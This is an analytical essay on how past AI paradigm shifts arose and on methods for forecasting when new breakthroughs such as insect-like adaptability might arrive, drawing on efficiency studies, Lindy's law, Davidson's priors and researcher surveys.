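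The revival of neural networks after 1986 was quick but incomplete. The International Neural Network Society had 3,500 members by 1989. A DARPA study proposed spending $390 million over eight years, but the agency approved $33 million over 28 months. During the 1990s many researchers moved on to other statistical methods that were easier to train and analyse.

### From hand-designed features to deep learning

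In the 2000s most programs for recognising objects relied on features designed by people. A popular one, SIFT, divides a small patch of a picture into 16 cells and measures the strength of edges in eight directions in each cell, which gives 128 numbers. A second program then learned which numbers went with a cat or a car. SIFT could recognise a detail at different sizes and angles, but it did not improve with more data, because only the second program learned. Deep networks learn both the features and which objects they go with.

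An annual contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, compared the two approaches. Programs trained on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, then made five guesses at the category of each new picture. A picture counted as an error if all five were wrong.

| Year | Entry | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Winner, hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Winner, hand-designed features | 25.8% |
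| 2012 | Runner-up, hand-designed features | 26.2% |
| 2012 | Winner, AlexNet (deep network) | 15.3% |
| 2014 | Winner, deep network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Winner, deep network | 3.6% |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, a deep neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012. By 2014 almost all the leading entries were deep networks, so competitors took about two years to adopt them.

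The main ideas behind AlexNet were much older. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten digits. It had about 10,000 weights and learned from 7,291 examples in three days. AlexNet had 60 million weights, about 6,000 times as many, and learned from about 165 times as many pictures. Its training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. It also used newer techniques, such as randomly switching off units during training so that the network did not depend too heavily on a few of them.

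Some researchers saw AlexNet, like the transformer, as an improvement on existing methods, while others saw it as a new paradigm. LeCun, Hinton and a small group of others had expected neural networks to succeed, but most computer vision researchers had not. Fei-Fei Li, whose team released ImageNet in 2009, thought the field needed far more data, and she did not build the dataset specifically for neural networks.

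### From one task at a time to pre-training on text

In the mid-2010s, researchers usually trained a separate network for each language task, using examples labelled for that task. A network trained to judge film reviews could not answer questions about a news story, and many tasks had only a few thousand labelled examples. Pre-training got around this shortage by first teaching a network to predict ordinary text, which needs no labels.

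OpenAI's first GPT model, released in June 2018, had 117 million weights and learned from about 7,000 unpublished books. After brief further training on each of twelve tasks, it beat the previous best result on nine. Google's BERT, released that October, trained on 3.3 billion words and raised the best score on a collection of language tests by 7.7 points, to 80.5.

Predicting text was an old idea. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had generated imitation English from the statistics of letters and words in 1948. The transformer was only a year old. Earlier language models often used an LSTM, a design from 1997 that processes words one at a time, in order. During training, a transformer processes all the words in a passage at once, which suits graphics chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate that at the computing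 levels of 2017, an LSTM needed about 77 times as much computation as a transformer to reach the same result.

Language researchers adopted pre-training within about a year, and Google was using BERT in its search engine by October 2019. The public noticed later, when ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer. According to Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, most of those five years went into scaling up. The transformer's inventors had presented it mainly as a better way to translate. Several groups had tried pre-training on text before 2018, so its success that year was less surprising to specialists than the in-context learning that appeared as the models grew.

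### From imitating text to practising reasoning

A model that imitates text learns what a solution looks like, but published solutions usually leave out the false starts, and a confident wrong step can look much like a correct one. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. It solved 74% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics exam, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

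OpenAI kept most of the method secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published one that works in three steps.

1. The model writes several solutions to a problem whose answer is known.
2. A program checks the final answers.
3. Training makes the better-than-average attempts more likely and the others less likely.

Learning from trial and error raised one DeepSeek model's score on the same exam from 15.6% to 71.0%. The idea was again an old one. In 1959, Arthur Samuel described a draughts program that improved through play, and in 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo learned both by imitating human games and by playing against itself.

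The method could not have worked much earlier, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to reinforce. If a model has a 15.6% chance of solving a problem, at least one of sixteen attempts will succeed about 93% of the time. If the chance is 0.01%, fewer than one in 600 sets of sixteen attempts will include a success. Pre-training, which used most of the data and computation, therefore had to come first. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training computation, though such models cost much more to run.

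Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1 within months while using less training computation. Many researchers had expected reinforcement learning to help with reasoning, and AlphaGo was an obvious precedent, but that precedent did not show which version of reinforcement learning would work. DeepSeek tried a search method like AlphaGo's and could not get it to work well at scale.

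### How long the ideas had waited

The age of an idea depends on whether one starts from its first broad form or from the last major piece to arrive.

| Change | Broad idea | Last major piece | Success | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical translation | Translation as code-breaking, 1949 | IBM's translation models, about 1990 | 2007 | 58 or 17 |
| Deep learning | Perceptron, about 1958 | Backpropagation for neural networks, 1986 | 2012 | 54 or 26 |
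| Pre-training on text | Imitation English, 1948 | Transformer, 2017 | 2018 | 70 or 1 |
| Learned reasoning | Samuel's draughts program, 1959 | Prompting models to reason in steps, 2022 | 2024 | 65 or 2 |

Every change took at least half a century from the broad idea to adoption, but the two recent ones took only a year or two once the last piece was in place. Faster adoption would be expected in a field with more people, more money and large computers already running, though two cases are few and a different choice of "last piece" would change the figures. A proposal such as sparse memory could be decades from adoption or close to it.

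Alexander argues that new paradigms have mattered because they let scaling continue after an old method stopped improving with more computation. ImageNet fits this argument well, since the best programs with hand-designed features improved by only two percentage points in two years. The transformer fits it less well, because LSTMs were still improving with more computation when it replaced them, though more slowly.

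### The bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

Sutton argues more broadly from the same history that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first but later holds progress back. Eventually a general method based on search or learning overtakes these programs, because it can use more computation as computation gets cheaper. In 1997, for example, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in the board game Go twenty years later.

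Statistical translation and AlexNet support his argument. Go supports only part of it, because faster computers alone did not make chess search methods work in Go. Go programs became strong only after researchers found a way in 2006 to search by sampling possible games, and later trained neural networks to judge positions.

Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied within about a week that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere rather than gone away. His main example is convolution, the design behind AlexNet. A unit connected to every point of a 200-by-200 picture needs 40,000 weights, and the network has to learn to recognise the same edge separately in each place. A convolutional unit takes input from a small window, perhaps five points by five, and reuses the same 25 weights across the picture. People built in the knowledge that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. Brooks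 says learning this from data would require many orders of magnitude more computation. He adds that people also choose the training data and write the labels.

Sutton and Brooks disagree less than their titles suggest, since Sutton lists convolution among the few assumptions that modern vision networks keep. The remaining problem, as a commenter on Brooks's post noted, is to build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Convolution mostly does this, but SIFT doesn't, because it reduces each patch to 128 numbers and later stages can't recover the discarded information.

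Brooks also thought rising costs would make Sutton's approach impractical. He pointed out that chips were improving more slowly and that self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computing, compared with 20 for a human brain. Companies have since spent far more than he considered sustainable, and the approach has kept working for language models. His objection still applies to small robots.

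All four winning methods were general and improved with more computation, as Sutton says they should. But each also needed a new idea first, and researchers did not arrive at any of them by enlarging the method that lost. These four cases therefore give little support to the view that scaling makes new ideas unnecessary, or that a good idea will succeed without scaling.

### A few large innovations or many small ones

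Between such changes, AI also becomes more efficient, so a given result takes less computation each year. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues investigated which innovations were responsible.

Researchers trained small models, with 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and replaced modern components with older ones to measure how much more computation the models then needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes they tested, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9 at this scale. Multiplying the separate savings would have given a factor of 21.7, so the savings partly overlapped.

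The transformer's advantage, however, grew with scale. Suppose that the part of the error that training can remove shrinks as C^(−a) for an LSTM and as C^(−b) for a transformer, where C is the computation and b is larger than a. The transformer's saving then grows in proportion to

C^(1 − a/b)

If a/b were 0.8, multiplying the computation by 100,000 would make the saving ten times larger. Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to the computing levels of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, and got these results:

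| Innovation | Saving in computation | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |

The savings multiply to about 3,360, and the shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale so that they add up to 100%. On these figures, two innovations account for 88% of the progress. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended the better balance in 2022 to replace an earlier rule that used too little data.

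The experiments used far less than 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version of the work, calls the extrapolation heroic because it covers about five orders of magnitude. A small error in either exponent would change the figure of 352 considerably. Gundlach and colleagues also assume that developers first followed the old rule for balancing model size and data, then the new one. They had little published work to draw on about how best to scale LSTMs, and they did no experiments on better training data. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho's.

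Data could explain much of the difference. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models from seven sets of published instructions on seven public text collections, with one set and one collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, well below the 44 that multiplying the two would give, so these gains overlap too. Beren Millidge had made a similar case in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, arguing that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all the progress that growth in computation doesn't explain.

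The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Patel and Han's oldest model, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the switch to transformers, which Gundlach and colleagues found to be the most important innovation. Both studies found modest savings from later changes in design. Patel and Han add that many of those changes also mattered because they stopped large training runs from breaking down. They also suspect that careful selection of data helps small models more than large ones.

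Estimates of the overall speed of progress are even less certain. Epoch AI found published estimates ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year, including error margins, and its best guess was about 10 times a year. Estimates also depend on which model is used as the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of one series of modern models would appear to rise 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

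This finding weakens the updated biological anchors forecast, which treats more efficient algorithms and more computation as separate sources of growth. If much of the measured gain in efficiency came from running one good design at larger scale, that gain would slow whenever spending on computation slowed. The finding also makes new paradigms harder to recognise, since a design that is only slightly better in a small model might be far better in a large one. The Hope model and test-time training could be examples.

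### Which changes get counted

Alexander's family tree leaves out statistical translation because it includes only the ancestors of today's chatbots. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever instead divides the recent past into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research from 2026, give or take a few years. Under this scheme, reasoning models arrived during the age of scaling and did not start a new age.

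Selecting innovations by how much computation they saved gives another list. One of the two large innovations that Gundlach and colleagues identify is a better ratio of data to model size, which saved more computation than most new components did. Hardly anyone would call it a change of paradigm in Kuhn's sense. How frequent such changes look depends on the length of the list, and historians can defend a long one or a short one.

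Every list of past paradigm changes omits the ideas that looked just as promising and failed. Writing in 1991, Olazaran treated the Boltzmann machine, a network based on an analogy with statistical physics, as one of the main innovations of the 1980s, alongside backpropagation. Today's language models use backpropagation but not the Boltzmann machine. In 1988 a DARPA manager announced that neural networks were more important than the atom bomb. That claim looked foolish in 2005 and looks less so now. Brooks observes that most revolutionary ideas are wrong, and that most researchers who leave the mainstream go in a wrong direction of their own. He considers himself extraordinarily lucky that his layered robots turned out to be useful. The successes therefore show that an unpopular idea can succeed, but not how likely any particular one is to succeed.

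These four changes are also poor evidence about how hard it will be to build a machine that keeps learning as a bee does, because none of them changed the practice of fixing a system's weights before release. Researchers measured each change mainly by gains in skill, such as fewer mistakes in labelling photographs, better translations or more exam problems solved, though pre-training and reasoning also made models better at unfamiliar tasks.

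## Forecasting when a breakthrough will come

AI may need new ideas to become as adaptable as an insect, and nobody can measure how far away those ideas are. Forecasters therefore work from how long earlier ideas took, how many ideas still seem to be missing, or what people in the field expect. Their estimates range from a few years to well over a century.

### Why trend lines work poorly for new ideas

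A trend line is useful when the causes of past change will continue. A language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve because developers keep doing the same thing on a larger scale, whereas a new idea changes what they do. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1957 that nobody can predict future knowledge in detail, because anyone who could fully describe a discovery would already have made it. Rougher forecasts are still possible, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones.

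The ImageNet contest shows how a new method can break a trend. A straight line through the winning error rates of 2010 and 2011 gives 23.4% for 2012. AlexNet won that year with 15.3%, which the line does not reach until 2015 or 2016. The line described fairly well the progress made with hand-designed features, which AlexNet did not use.

A rising trend can also mislead in the other direction, by overstating progress. In the comments on their post *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, the pseudonymous TsviBT (2023) warns against extrapolating something as vague as "capabilities". When search engines arrived, a computer could suddenly display a fine poem after a few keystrokes. Someone who ignored where the poem came from might have concluded that computers were learning to write.

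Scott Alexander nevertheless defends trend lines in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He expects that if language models stop improving, companies will spend a few months trying proposals they already have, find one that works and continue at about the same rate. A forecaster could then get the date right without knowing what the idea would be. This is plausible for broad measures such as the price of computation, which kept falling through several changes in how engineers made chips. But the "few months" is a guess, and 26 years passed between the revival of backpropagation in 1986 and AlexNet.

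Forecasters also lack a long record of adaptability to extrapolate from. ARC-AGI-3 began only in March 2026 and does not test lasting memory, and no one has spent decades measuring how quickly machines learn what a bee learns.

### Lindy's law

Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. In AI, it can be applied to the time a method goes without a successor. After T years without one, the chance of waiting more than t further years is

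T ÷ (T + t)

The formula follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the period between one paradigm and the next. If the T years since the last paradigm are a fraction f of that period, the whole period lasts T ÷ f years. The remaining wait is longer than t years exactly when f is smaller than T ÷ (T + t). Since f is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the probability of this is T ÷ (T + t).

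Alexander applies the rule to the transformer, which is nine years old. The chance of waiting more than another nine years for a successor is 9 ÷ 18, or one half, so the median wait is nine years. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9 ÷ 12, so the chance of a successor within three years is one in four. The table extends the calculation to other events on his family tree.

| An advance as large as | Years since | Median further wait | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
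|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 2 years | 60% | 83% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 9 years | 25% | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16 years | 16% | 38% |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 59 years | 5% | 14% |

The formula gives a one-in-four chance of a new paradigm within three to five years, which Alexander notes is roughly when people who think language models are enough expect human-level AI. The need for a new paradigm is therefore a poor reason to dismiss early dates. But the formula also gives a one-in-ten chance that the transformer's successor will take more than 81 years, so it doesn't justify counting on early dates either.

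The result depends heavily on which past event we count from, and the rule doesn't specify which to choose. The median is two years if matching an insect takes a change as large as reasoning models, but 59 years if it takes one as large as multi-layer networks.

Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the formula suggests. As a field uses up its easy discoveries, it usually gains researchers, and he argues the two effects roughly cancel out. But AI has gained researchers unusually fast. He also expects a new method to spread quickly once someone finds it, because companies already own enough computers to train it at full size.

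However, the number of researchers may be a poor guide to how many are looking for new paradigms. Alexander himself says that leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works. One of his readers at Astral Codex Ten similarly argued that a company that trains a new model every couple of months has little reason to build one that keeps learning after release. The search could therefore be slow now and speed up sharply if scaling stalls. No formula based on past intervals would capture that change.

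The assumption that today is a random moment can also be disputed. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argued that more people ask when AI will arrive as its arrival gets closer. If the number of people asking doubles every five years, about half of everyone who ever asks will do so in the last five years, however long the total wait, so a typical person asking should expect a short wait. But people in an equally fast-growing field could have reasoned the same way in 1985, and most would have been wrong.

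Applying Lindy's law to the transformer each year from 2018 to 2021 would have given median dates for its replacement of 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025. All four dates passed without a successor, unless reasoning models count as one. These misses are weak evidence against the rule, because all four forecasts concern the same wait and their failures are not independent. They are stronger evidence that a forecaster can learn little from a single interval.

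### Counting years of failure

Lindy's law uses only the length of the wait so far. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) also considers how hard the problem looked at the outset. He forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person at no greater cost. The same method can be used to forecast when AI will match a bee, which may be much easier.

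Davidson starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If all we know is that the sun has risen on all N days so far, the rule puts that chance at (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2). Davidson treats each year of AI research since 1956 as one trial. By 2020 the field had failed 64 times, so the chance of another failure in the next year was 65 in 66. Over the 16 years to 2036, this gives about a 20% chance of success.

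The trouble is what the rule would have implied in 1956: a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. Defining a trial as a month instead of a year would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. Few people would expect so much of any ambitious project, so Davidson replaces the 50% with a smaller starting chance of 1 in X. With his preferred settings, the chance of success in the next m years, after n years of failure, works out as

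m ÷ (X + n + m − 1)

The chance for 2020 to 2036 is 4.2% (16 ÷ 379) if X is 300, 8.9% if X is 100, and 1.5% if X is 1,000.

#### Choosing the starting chance

Davidson looked for X in the histories of comparable projects:

- Scientific fields have often achieved the ambitious technologies they aimed for. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but they are all successes, so he adjusts for that and suggests about 1 in 300.
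- Fields were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies in 2020. Since he expected fewer than one every twenty years, the chance for each should be below 1 in 100.
- Only about two past developments transformed work and society as much as AGI might, which suggests a chance below 1 in 130.
- Mathematicians solve a notable open conjecture with a chance of about 1 in 170 a year. These are the best data of the four but the least like AI.

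He calls all these arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure.

Decades of failure lower the forecast surprisingly little. If the annual chance of success starts at 1 in 300, 64 failed years lower it only to 1 in 364. Someone who thinks success is very unlikely soon therefore needs a reason beyond the failed attempts since the 1950s to think the problem was extremely hard from the beginning.

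#### Years, researchers or computation

A year of research in 1960 involved far fewer people and much less computing than a year does now. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% rise in the total research done so far, or in the computation used to develop the largest systems. Both have grown quickly, so recent years contain more trials. The central estimate for 2036 is 4% when trials are defined by calendar years, 8% by research effort, and 15% by computation.

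The computation figure averages a cautious case, in which the largest training run by 2036 costs $100 million, and an aggressive one, in which it costs $100 billion. Within a few years, developers were spending more than $100 million on a single run. An updated calculation would have to allow for this faster growth, but also count all the extra computation since 2020 as more failed trials.

Davidson's overall estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 8%, with a plausible range of 1 to 18%. The estimate for 2100 was only 20%. If AGI had not arrived by 2025, the estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%.

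#### What the method leaves out

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the model, called the approach useless because research has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success could bear on all later ones. Davidson's reply, in the original report, is that the trials need not be real as long as the resulting spread of dates is reasonable. He finds that this spread depends much more on his inputs than on the idea of repeated trials.

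A more serious limitation is that the method ignores all evidence about how close the field is to success. It counts a system that can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game in a few minutes as one more failure, just as it counts a program from 1957. Davidson acknowledges this limitation, and that some people will consider the ignored evidence the most important.

Davidson also tested versions in which AGI takes several steps in a fixed order. In these versions, the chance of finishing in any one year starts very low, climbs for decades and then slowly declines. After about fifty years, the results came within a factor of two of those from the simple version, because the multi-step versions make no assumption about how many steps remain, so there might be only one. Someone who is confident that several remain should expect a longer wait.

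The method can be applied to insects, though only as an illustration. If serious attempts to build an insect-like machine began with Rodney Brooks's work about forty years ago, the chance of success in the next ten years would be 20% under Laplace's rule, 7% if X is 100 and 3% if X is 300. Forty may not be the right number of trials, because insect-like robots have had far less money than AI as a whole, and a general advance in AI might solve their problems too.

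### Counting insights

In its forecasting model, the Median Group, a small research organisation, assumed that AI advances by accumulating insights, meaning fundamental gains in understanding that let machines do more with the same resources. The group treated these insights separately from growth in computation, which it thought could not solve the problem alone.

A forecast of this kind needs a list of past insights and an estimate of what share of the necessary ones people have found. Call that share q. If insights arrive at a steady rate and the field has been working for T years, the remaining wait is

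T × (1 − q) ÷ q

After 70 years of research, the remaining wait is 70 years if researchers have found half the insights, about 18 if they have found 80%, and about 8 if they have found 90%. The length of the list doesn't affect the wait, since a longer list raises both the rate of discovery and the number still to find. Researchers can use the list to check whether the rate has been steady, but the forecast date depends almost entirely on q, the fraction of insights already found, which nobody knows. A forecaster with no idea what q is might treat every value as equally likely, and the formula then becomes Lindy's law again.

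If the forecaster instead assumes a fixed number of missing ideas, the forecast depends heavily on the length of the list. Suppose three ideas are missing. If historians count 60 insights in 70 years, three more should take about three and a half years. If they count only six, like the landmarks on Alexander's tree, three more should take 35 years. The calculation makes sense only if the missing ideas are about as large as the ones on the list, and it is hard to judge the size of an idea before someone has had it.

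### A worked example with one advance and three

The following example is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that advances of the right size arrive at random, at a constant average rate of one every nine years. The chance of at least one within t years is

1 − e^(−t/9)

which is 67% for ten years. This is higher than the 53% from Lindy's law because the rate is assumed to be known. Lindy's law allows for the possibility that the true rate is much slower.

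Now suppose a machine as adaptable as an insect needs three advances. If they have to come in sequence, each one building on the last, the chance of having all three within ten years is

1 − e^(−r) × (1 + r + r²/2)

where r is the number of advances expected in that time, here 10 ÷ 9. If separate teams can work on all three at once, and each advance takes nine years on average, the chance is 67% multiplied by itself twice.

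| Advances needed | Order | Average wait for each | Chance of all within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 9 years | 67% |
| Two | In sequence | 9 years | 31% |
| Three | In parallel | 9 years | 30% |
| Three | In sequence | 9 years | 10% |
| Three | In sequence | 3 years | 65% |

If three advances are needed instead of one, the chance falls from 67% to 10%, and tripling the rate of advances brings it almost back to 67%. Two people could therefore agree on exactly what is missing and still disagree about whether it will probably arrive within a decade, if they assume different rates.

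Uncertainty about the rate of advances also affects the forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that advances come every 3 years or every 27 years on average. The chance of three advances in sequence within ten years is 65% in the fast case and less than 1% in the slow case, for an average of about 33%. This is about three times the chance at a fixed rate of one advance every 9 years, even though 9 is the geometric mean of 3 and 27.

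#### How many advances, and in what order

No one knows how many breakthroughs are needed, in what order, or how quickly they will come. Three proposed advances, letting weights change during use, planning with a world model and learning from experience, may be separate or parts of one. It seems they can be developed in parallel rather than in sequence, since research groups are working on all of them now, but combining them could require a further idea that nobody can look for until the parts work.

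A commenter on TsviBT's post argued that there can't be very many independent, extremely hard obstacles to intelligence, because evolution got past all of them by blind variation and selection. Judging by language models, engineers seem able to overcome at least some of these obstacles far faster than evolution did. The argument is stronger for a bee than for a person, since a bee's brain and genome leave less room for complicated solutions. But a smaller search might take a long time to solve a problem that evolution solved with a vast one.

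Another commenter thought the rate of breakthroughs depends on how many new components researchers have to experiment with. When a field has had no new ones for a while and has tried most combinations, blind tinkering is less likely to succeed, and progress needs deeper understanding. AI had recently gained many components, some of them from scaling itself, so he expected more advances than usual for at least a few years, though he could not say which. He thought the estimate should fall if a year or two passed without a significant advance.

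TsviBT was more doubtful, and in 2023 gave a 3 to 10% chance of AGI within roughly the next 10 to 15 years. The table shows about the same probability for three advances in sequence, but the match means little because a different rate would have changed the table's figures.

### The record of famous forecasts

One of Alexander's sceptical readers said he would take AI forecasts more seriously if they came with careful comparisons to failed predictions of the past. The best-known failed predictions came from people who thought a breakthrough was far away.

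By his own later account, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903, about ten weeks after a *New York Times* editorial suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years. Wilbur's mistake is more interesting because he knew as much about the problem as anyone alive.

In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and, as he later told it, soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, each of those could split another atom, and the reaction would grow by itself. But Szilard did not know which element would work. Chemists in Berlin discovered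 that uranium atoms split in 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942, about nine years after Szilard had the idea.

Computer Go is the closest precedent for forecasting a breakthrough in AI. After a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before one beat people at Go, but it took 19. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that it would take perhaps ten more years. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol less than two years later. Coulom presumably understood the methods of the day, but AlphaGo added deep networks to them.

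These stories are a biased sample, because people remember sceptics who were quickly proved wrong, while those who correctly said that something would not happen within twenty years rarely become famous for it. Optimists have often been wrong too. In the late 1950s, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took about forty. In 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha expected someone to find a way to control fusion power within two decades, and no fusion power station is running yet.

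The cases are fair evidence that experts can miss a breakthrough that is very close, but they don't show how often this happens. To find out, someone would have to collect forecasts before the outcomes were known, then count both those that were too early and those that were too late.

### What researchers expect

In surveys, at least, everyone answers the same question before the outcome is known. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 475 people took part, 67% of them working mainly in universities and 53% based in North America. The survey accompanied the work of a panel of 24 researchers between summer 2024 and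 spring 2025.

The 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. AAAI (2025) reports that 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, meaning AI with a physical body, and warns that this group was self-selected. For another chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, 36% answered. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% comes from roughly 150 to 170 people, most of whom probably had a special interest in the subject.

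The survey question did not define "current AI approaches", so one respondent might include long reasoning and another might exclude it. The question was about whether scaling is enough for AGI, not about when AGI will come or what it takes to be as adaptable as an insect. A researcher who expected the missing idea to appear the following month would still belong to the 76%. The survey is therefore good evidence that doubts about scaling were common among the researchers who answered, but almost no evidence that the wait for AGI will be long. It also predates the large gains on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3.

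The answers on embodied AI are more relevant to matching an insect. About 75% of respondents agreed that having a body matters for the future of AI research, and 80% thought that ideas about embodiment from psychology, neuroscience and philosophy would help. Only 35% considered artificial evolution a promising route. The chapter suggested that the field might already have some or even most of the building blocks for a robot with human-level intelligence, and identified no obstacle in principle.

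Forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone are unstable. In an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the overall forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, which is 69 years later, even though an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey of an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that it does arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, was 2047. The survey defined AGI as outdoing a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly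 non-physical occupation. A machine could match a bee long before it met that standard. Because the standard leaves out mainly physical work, a machine could also meet it and still be unable to fly through a gust of wind.

The institute also concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a better test of expert forecasts than the stories about Rutherford and the Wrights, because the institute collected the forecasts before the results came in. It is a reason to move the experts' dates earlier, but it's hard to say by how much, because someone can underestimate how fast benchmark scores will rise under present methods and still be right that a missing idea will take decades.

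### Whether AI will speed up the search

A breakthrough could come sooner than all these forecasts predict if AI starts to do the research. In the worked example, tripling the rate of advances raises the chance of three in sequence within ten years from 10% to 65%.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders have reason to treat the figure cautiously. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. AI can lead a large share of the work and still speed up progress only modestly, because the remaining work can limit the overall pace.

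Suppose that research consists of tasks done one after another, and that AI does 26% of the work instantly while the rest takes as long as before. Research then takes 74% of the original time, so it goes about 1.35 times as fast. In the worked example, this would raise the chance of three advances in sequence from 10% to 19%. To triple the rate, AI would have to do two-thirds of the work instantly. Real research could speed up by more than this calculation suggests, because people whose tasks disappear can start other projects, or by less, because experiments may still have to wait for computers.

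The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts this process in detail. In December 2025, the group pushed back its date for the full automation of coding by three to five years compared with its previous model. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up research before that point.

Speeding up engineering is also different from finding a new idea. Kirgis and colleagues tested both in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) by giving agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Repeating one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome. Two cases cannot establish a success rate, and the researchers were judging rival answers to their own questions. Still, these tests suggest that AI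 can already shorten the time between having an idea and testing it. There is less evidence so far that it can supply the idea.

Researchers disagree about whether that gap will close by itself. One participant in the discussion of TsviBT's post thinks creativity is mostly combining existing concepts. On this view, present models have nearly all the tools they need and lack only persistence and the habit of noticing when their own work is poor. The participant expects more varied training to supply both. TsviBT thinks models lack something more basic, which even young children have when they figure out how the world works.

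TsviBT once proposed a test for this. Engineers would remove every mention of angular momentum, the quantity that keeps a spinning top upright, from a model's training data, then give the model some examples and see whether it could learn to reason about the concept. Another commenter expected that a near-future reasoning model could notice the quantity by itself. TsviBT replied that this would not be very surprising, and that the angular momentum example had been confused, because the history of such a concept is spread over many other ideas that engineers would also have to remove.

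TsviBT has since listed other results that would count as signs of AGI. One is an AI coming up, by itself, with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own. Another is a system matching the language models of the time with 300 times less training data, without simply copying what a larger model has learned. The second result would be direct evidence of better sample efficiency, and engineers could measure it even if people disagreed about what counts as a new paradigm.
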